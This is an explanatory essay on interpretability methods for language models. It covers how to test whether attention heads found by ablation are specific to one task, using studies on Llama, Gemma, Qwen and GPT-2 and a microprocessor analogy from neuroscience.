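For line breaks, the heads that compare the character count with the line width should probably be scored separately for each number of characters left in the line. Ablating one head may do little damage on average but a lot at the distances from the line's end where its output varies most. Outside researchers can't run this test on Haiku because its weights aren't public, but *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same line-wrapping setup to open models.

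## Heads that matter on every task

A head can rank first for a behaviour because nearly every task depends on it. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed head 29 in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's average accuracy on two maths tests fell by 81.3 percentage points. Removing the model's five most maths-specific heads together caused a smaller drop. But zeroing head 29 also lowered scores by 63.4 points on writing code and 37.9 on general multiple-choice tests, so the head isn't specific to maths. On maths word problems, the damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one coding test, it always returned a function for checking whether a number is prime, whatever the question, and on another it printed rows of backticks. Its scores for swearing and rhyming did not fall, so the head isn't needed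 for every task.

A component can have such broad effects for different reasons. An early head may supply basic information about words and phrases that all later layers build on. Another may carry words from the body of the prompt to the last position, which helps on tasks involving either sums or names. A third may contribute hardly any information but keep the residual stream within the range that later layers received in training. Mean ablation identifies this last kind of head, because replacing its output with a constant average does little harm.

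General-purpose heads can rank first by causal effect even after a model is fine-tuned on one narrow task. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a text version of a decision task from neuroscience. Each prompt gave numbers for motion and colour, and the model had to choose left or right based on whichever one the prompt named. Lin then ablated one head at a time. The heads whose ablation hurt performance most were mostly in later layers, and their average attention patterns showed nothing specific to the task. In a GPT-2 trained on the task from scratch, only first-layer heads had a large effect when ablated, and those heads attended to the numbers.

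Lin hypothesises that the top heads in the fine-tuned model support language in general. That seems plausible, because the model scores a point only if it writes a valid answer, so any head it needs to do that will rank high. Repeating the ablations on a second task would test the hypothesis.

### Transistors that seemed to belong to one game

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they infer a brain region's function from the effects of damage. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this approach and several others on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and Atari's games console that engineers understand completely. They disabled one of its 3,510 transistors at a time by forcing it to stay on, started one of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall), and checked whether the system drew the first frame.

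| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to read the 186 transistors in the third row as specific to particular games, as if the chip had Donkey Kong transistors. A transistor helps perform a simple operation such as adding two binary digits, and whether a game needs it depends on which operations the game's code uses. Suppose a transistor handles the carry in an addition, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that carries a digit before drawing its first frame. Disabling the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop any other game that carries a digit that early.

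The 1,560 transistors that stop every game are like head 29 in Llama, and testing a second game shows that they are general. The 186 that appear specific are harder to interpret, because a component can pass a test of specificity and still perform a general function that the other tasks tested don't use. Jonas and Kording suggest controlling exactly which code the processor runs, for example by making it repeat the same sum. The equivalent for a language model is to compare tasks that differ in only one operation.

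Jonas and Kording are wary of generalising from chips to brains, and the same caution applies to trained networks, which often have backup components and spread work over many parts. But the problem with the Donkey Kong reading doesn't depend on these differences.

### Circuits for six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested specificity in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the task with John and Mary, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The procedure was:

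1. For each of 1,000 prompts, score every head and MLP layer with a gradient estimate and keep the top 10 per cent.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these lists.
3. Zero the circuit and measure accuracy on 200 other prompts.

Consistency is the average share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity depends on what happens when the researchers remove the circuits of other tasks:

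specificity gap = accuracy a task loses without its own circuit − average accuracy it loses without another task's circuit.

If addition loses 60 points without the addition circuit and an average of 58 without one of the other five, the gap is 2 points. The researchers also repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons. They used two gradient methods throughout. One was a version of integrated gradients, and the other was relevance patching, which modifies the gradient calculation in a similar way to GIM.

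| Units | Gradient method | Median consistency | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made of heads or MLP layers, a task's circuit is much the same from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing its own. The difference was still only 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for MLP layers under mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average. These components therefore matter to every task for some reason beyond supplying a constant that keeps activations in range.

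Neuron circuits are far more specific, but most of the neurons that matter change from prompt to prompt, so a task's circuit can miss the parts that choose the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also built circuits from features, directions that a second network learns to pick out of the residual stream. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the John and Mary prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. The shared features probably represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

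For heads and MLP layers, the choice of gradient method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. With integrated gradients, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits found with the two gradient methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

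Part of the overlap between tasks comes from the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10 per cent is about 24 components, and under integrated gradients nearly all of them were MLP layers. Any two lists of 24 MLP layers drawn from 26 must share at least 22. Removing that many MLP layers would probably ruin performance on any task, so a gap near zero in this model is weak evidence about how work is divided among its components. The result is more informative for the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contained many more heads and overlapped less. Their average gaps under integrated gradients were still below 3 points.

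The researchers also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that belonged to only one circuit. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The addition circuit therefore seems to contain a part specific to addition, which comparing whole circuits had hidden.

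### Three heads that all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits under integrated gradients. Fourteen were MLP layers, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. The researchers ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each head attended from the last position. L4H10 means head 10 in layer 4.

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text token | Attention to the body of the prompt | Attention to the last token |
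|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76.2% | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| L9H21 | 42.0% | 38.9% | 13.7% |
| L15H18 | 14.4% | 73.7% | 2.0% |

L4H10 behaves as an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the start of the text. That suggests a support role but doesn't explain its high rank. The start-of-text token is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts and has no earlier tokens to influence it, so the head reads the same value there on both. The head's score must come from a change in how much attention it gives that token, or from something it reads elsewhere, perhaps while working at an earlier position.

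L15H18 looks more like a reusable operation. It attends to the body of the prompt more than 99.9 per cent of the model's heads do, and much of that attention goes to the words the task depends on. It gives 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in the addition task, 47 per cent to the words "true" and "false" in the logic task, and 47 per cent to the names in the John and Mary task. L9H21 could have either role, or both. It divides its attention between the start token and the body, and on multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels more than about 90 per cent of heads do.

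Attention shows where a head reads but not what it writes or whether later layers use it. Patching could help to show whether L15H18 carries the relevant words to the last position or only supports processing in general. If it carries the words, copying its output from one addition prompt into another should move the prediction towards the first prompt's answer, and the same should work with names. If it only supports processing in general, its output from another prompt should do about as well as its own.

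*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises the possibility that shared components are a sign of good design. Training might favour operations that a model can reuse, such as retrieving a word from the prompt, and this could help it generalise. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in GPT-2 medium, the circuit for the John and Mary task shared 78 per cent of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Both tasks require selecting a word from the prompt, so a shared method is a reasonable explanation. It is a less obvious explanation for the overlap between the circuits for addition and school science. Overlap alone can't show which explanation is right. Even if L15H18 is a reusable reading head, its place in the addition ranking doesn't explain how the model adds.

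### Removing the wrong part of an attention layer

Before testing whether a head is specific to a task, researchers have to make sure they have removed only that head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared the correct method with a faulty shortcut that came from existing code.

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers, and an output matrix mixes all 12 heads into every output channel. Zeroing 64 channels after this step removes only a small part of the intended head's contribution, along with a small part of every other head's.

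Suppose a layer has two heads that output 3 and 1. The output matrix adds them to get channel 1 and subtracts the second from the first to get channel 2.

| Intervention | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Zero the first head before mixing | 1 | −1 |
| Zero channel 1 after mixing | 0 | 2 |

The last row still contains the first head's contribution to channel 2 and has lost the second head's contribution to channel 1. The resulting numbers look like ordinary ablation effects, so the fault isn't visible in the ranking. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the effects from the two methods were again almost uncorrelated (r = 0.001), and their top five heads again did not overlap. A short automatic test can catch the error by checking that the code zeroes only the chosen head's inputs to the output matrix.

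### Accuracy at its floor or ceiling

The same study shows how accuracy can hide damage. On the target task, continuing a repeated list of four words, GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of prompts right. On the control task, adding two numbers up to 20, it got every prompt wrong.

An ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero. If the model got no arithmetic right and a researcher measured specificity with accuracy, any head whose ablation harmed copying would look specific to copying, even if the model needed it for every task. When accuracy is near 100 per cent, an ablation can reduce the right word's probability from 95 to 55 per cent without changing any answer, so accuracy stays the same.

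A task can also be at its floor when accuracy is well above zero. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Gemma 2 2B answered about 51 per cent of the held-out true-or-false questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. An ablation can't remove an ability the model doesn't have, so the lack of a specific effect on this task is not informative.

The ablation study therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall at any level of accuracy. The average was −0.83 for copying, or a probability of about 44 per cent, and −7.44 for arithmetic, or about 0.06 per cent. This measure avoids the floor in accuracy, but the tasks still aren't fully comparable. GPT-2 small can't do these sums, so a fall in the log-probability of the right answer mostly reflects a weaker general tendency to produce suitable text. The arithmetic prompts can reveal broad disruption, but comparing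 copying with another skill the model has would be a stronger test.

### The top heads against random heads

With these faults corrected, the study ranked all 144 heads on half of the copying prompts and remeasured the top five on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the top five. No set in either group had an average drop as large as that of the top five, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow.

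The top five heads were almost certain to have a larger average effect than five random heads, because the rankings from the two halves of the data agreed so closely. If the ranking were perfectly stable, the top five would have the largest average effect of any five heads, and a random draw would pick the same five about once in 481 million draws. Random heads were a harder comparison in the truthfulness experiments, where the researchers trained the best edit they could at each site.

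To test specificity, the study subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 for the top five heads, whose effect on arithmetic was about two-thirds as large as their effect on copying. Random sets of heads averaged 0.011 but varied widely, and 7.8 per cent of them had a difference at least as large as the top five's (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, reported under a commitment made in advance, the top five's difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). There is therefore no good evidence that these five heads are specific to copying in GPT-2 small.

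The test can give a clear positive result. In DistilGPT2, the top five heads had an average effect of 0.586 on copying and a difference of 0.492, and no random set matched that difference (p = 0.001).

Four of the top five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. None is among the four induction heads in the John and Mary circuit, although the copying task is a simple case of what induction heads do. Redundancy among the heads that can copy probably explains part of this. The top five are the heads with the largest effect on copying, not those whose effects differ most between tasks, so the negative result doesn't rule out task-specific heads further down the list.

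### A test with two heads and two tasks

Suppose removing each of two heads lowers the log-probability of the right answer by these amounts:

| Head removed | Loss on copying | Loss on arithmetic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Head A ranks first for copying, but 90 per cent of its effect also appears on arithmetic. Head B is a better candidate for a mechanism specific to copying. Head A still belongs in the ranking if the goal is to predict what happens when that head fails.

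The difference for B might only mean that copying is easier to disrupt. To check, a researcher can find other heads in the same layers with a similar effect on copying. If removing those heads lowers performance by an average of 0.9 on copying and 0.7 on arithmetic, the fragility of copying accounts for 0.2 of B's difference, leaving 0.6 unexplained. Finding another head whose removal damages arithmetic but not copying would be even stronger evidence, because a difference in fragility between the tasks could not explain both results.

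The numbers also depend on the state of the rest of the model, since a head's effect can change sign within one task when other heads are missing. As with the transistors, the result applies only to the tasks in the table. Head B might identify repeated words, in which case it would also matter for the John and Mary task. Testing it on more tasks would narrow down what it does.

### Heads that matter mainly for one ability

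Bair and colleagues looked for specific heads in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Testing every head separately takes about a thousand evaluations in Llama 3.1 8B. Instead, they removed many random sets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. The regression includes a penalty that pushes most estimates to zero, which suits a task that depends on only a few heads. This method can work with as few as 100 evaluations, but it assumes the heads' effects are additive.

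They filtered out heads like head 29, whose removal damaged several abilities, and then zeroed the top five remaining heads together. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Ability | Change in that ability | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths word problems | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Writing code | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 |
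| Qwen 2.5 7B | Maths word problems | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Writing code | −49.0 | −1.8 |

Filtering helps keep the losses on general tests small. But it can't create a head that has a large effect on maths and little on anything else, so the table is good evidence that such heads exist.

The maths heads are unlikely to be specific to writing long answers, even though the word problems require a written solution and the general tests are all multiple choice. The heads found with word problems also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a set of simple sums, which was multiple choice too. Heads found with the sums lowered accuracy on word problems by 37.2 points.

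Most of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B comes from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13. Removing them lowered accuracy on word problems by 35 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both in a 2024 study of arithmetic, which found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. They seem to fetch the numbers for a calculation, which is a more precise description than "maths heads", and other parts of the model must do the rest. In preliminary tests, models that kept only their task-specific heads performed poorly.

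The remaining places in the top five are less reliable. With 100 evaluations, the regression recovered on average only a third of the five heads that rank highest when each head is removed separately, and with 300 it recovered just over half.

Whether a head seems specific to one task depends on which other tasks are tested. Bair and colleagues also tested Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One or two heads accounted for most of the losses on all three subjects. Removing one head reduced accuracy to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, while the average on three general tests hardly changed. Removing it also reduced accuracy to about 25 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with a very similar question format. Bair and colleagues therefore describe it as a head for knowledge-based multiple-choice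 questions, and they found no equivalent in Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher who used only the biology questions and the three general tests might have concluded that the head was specific to hazardous biology.
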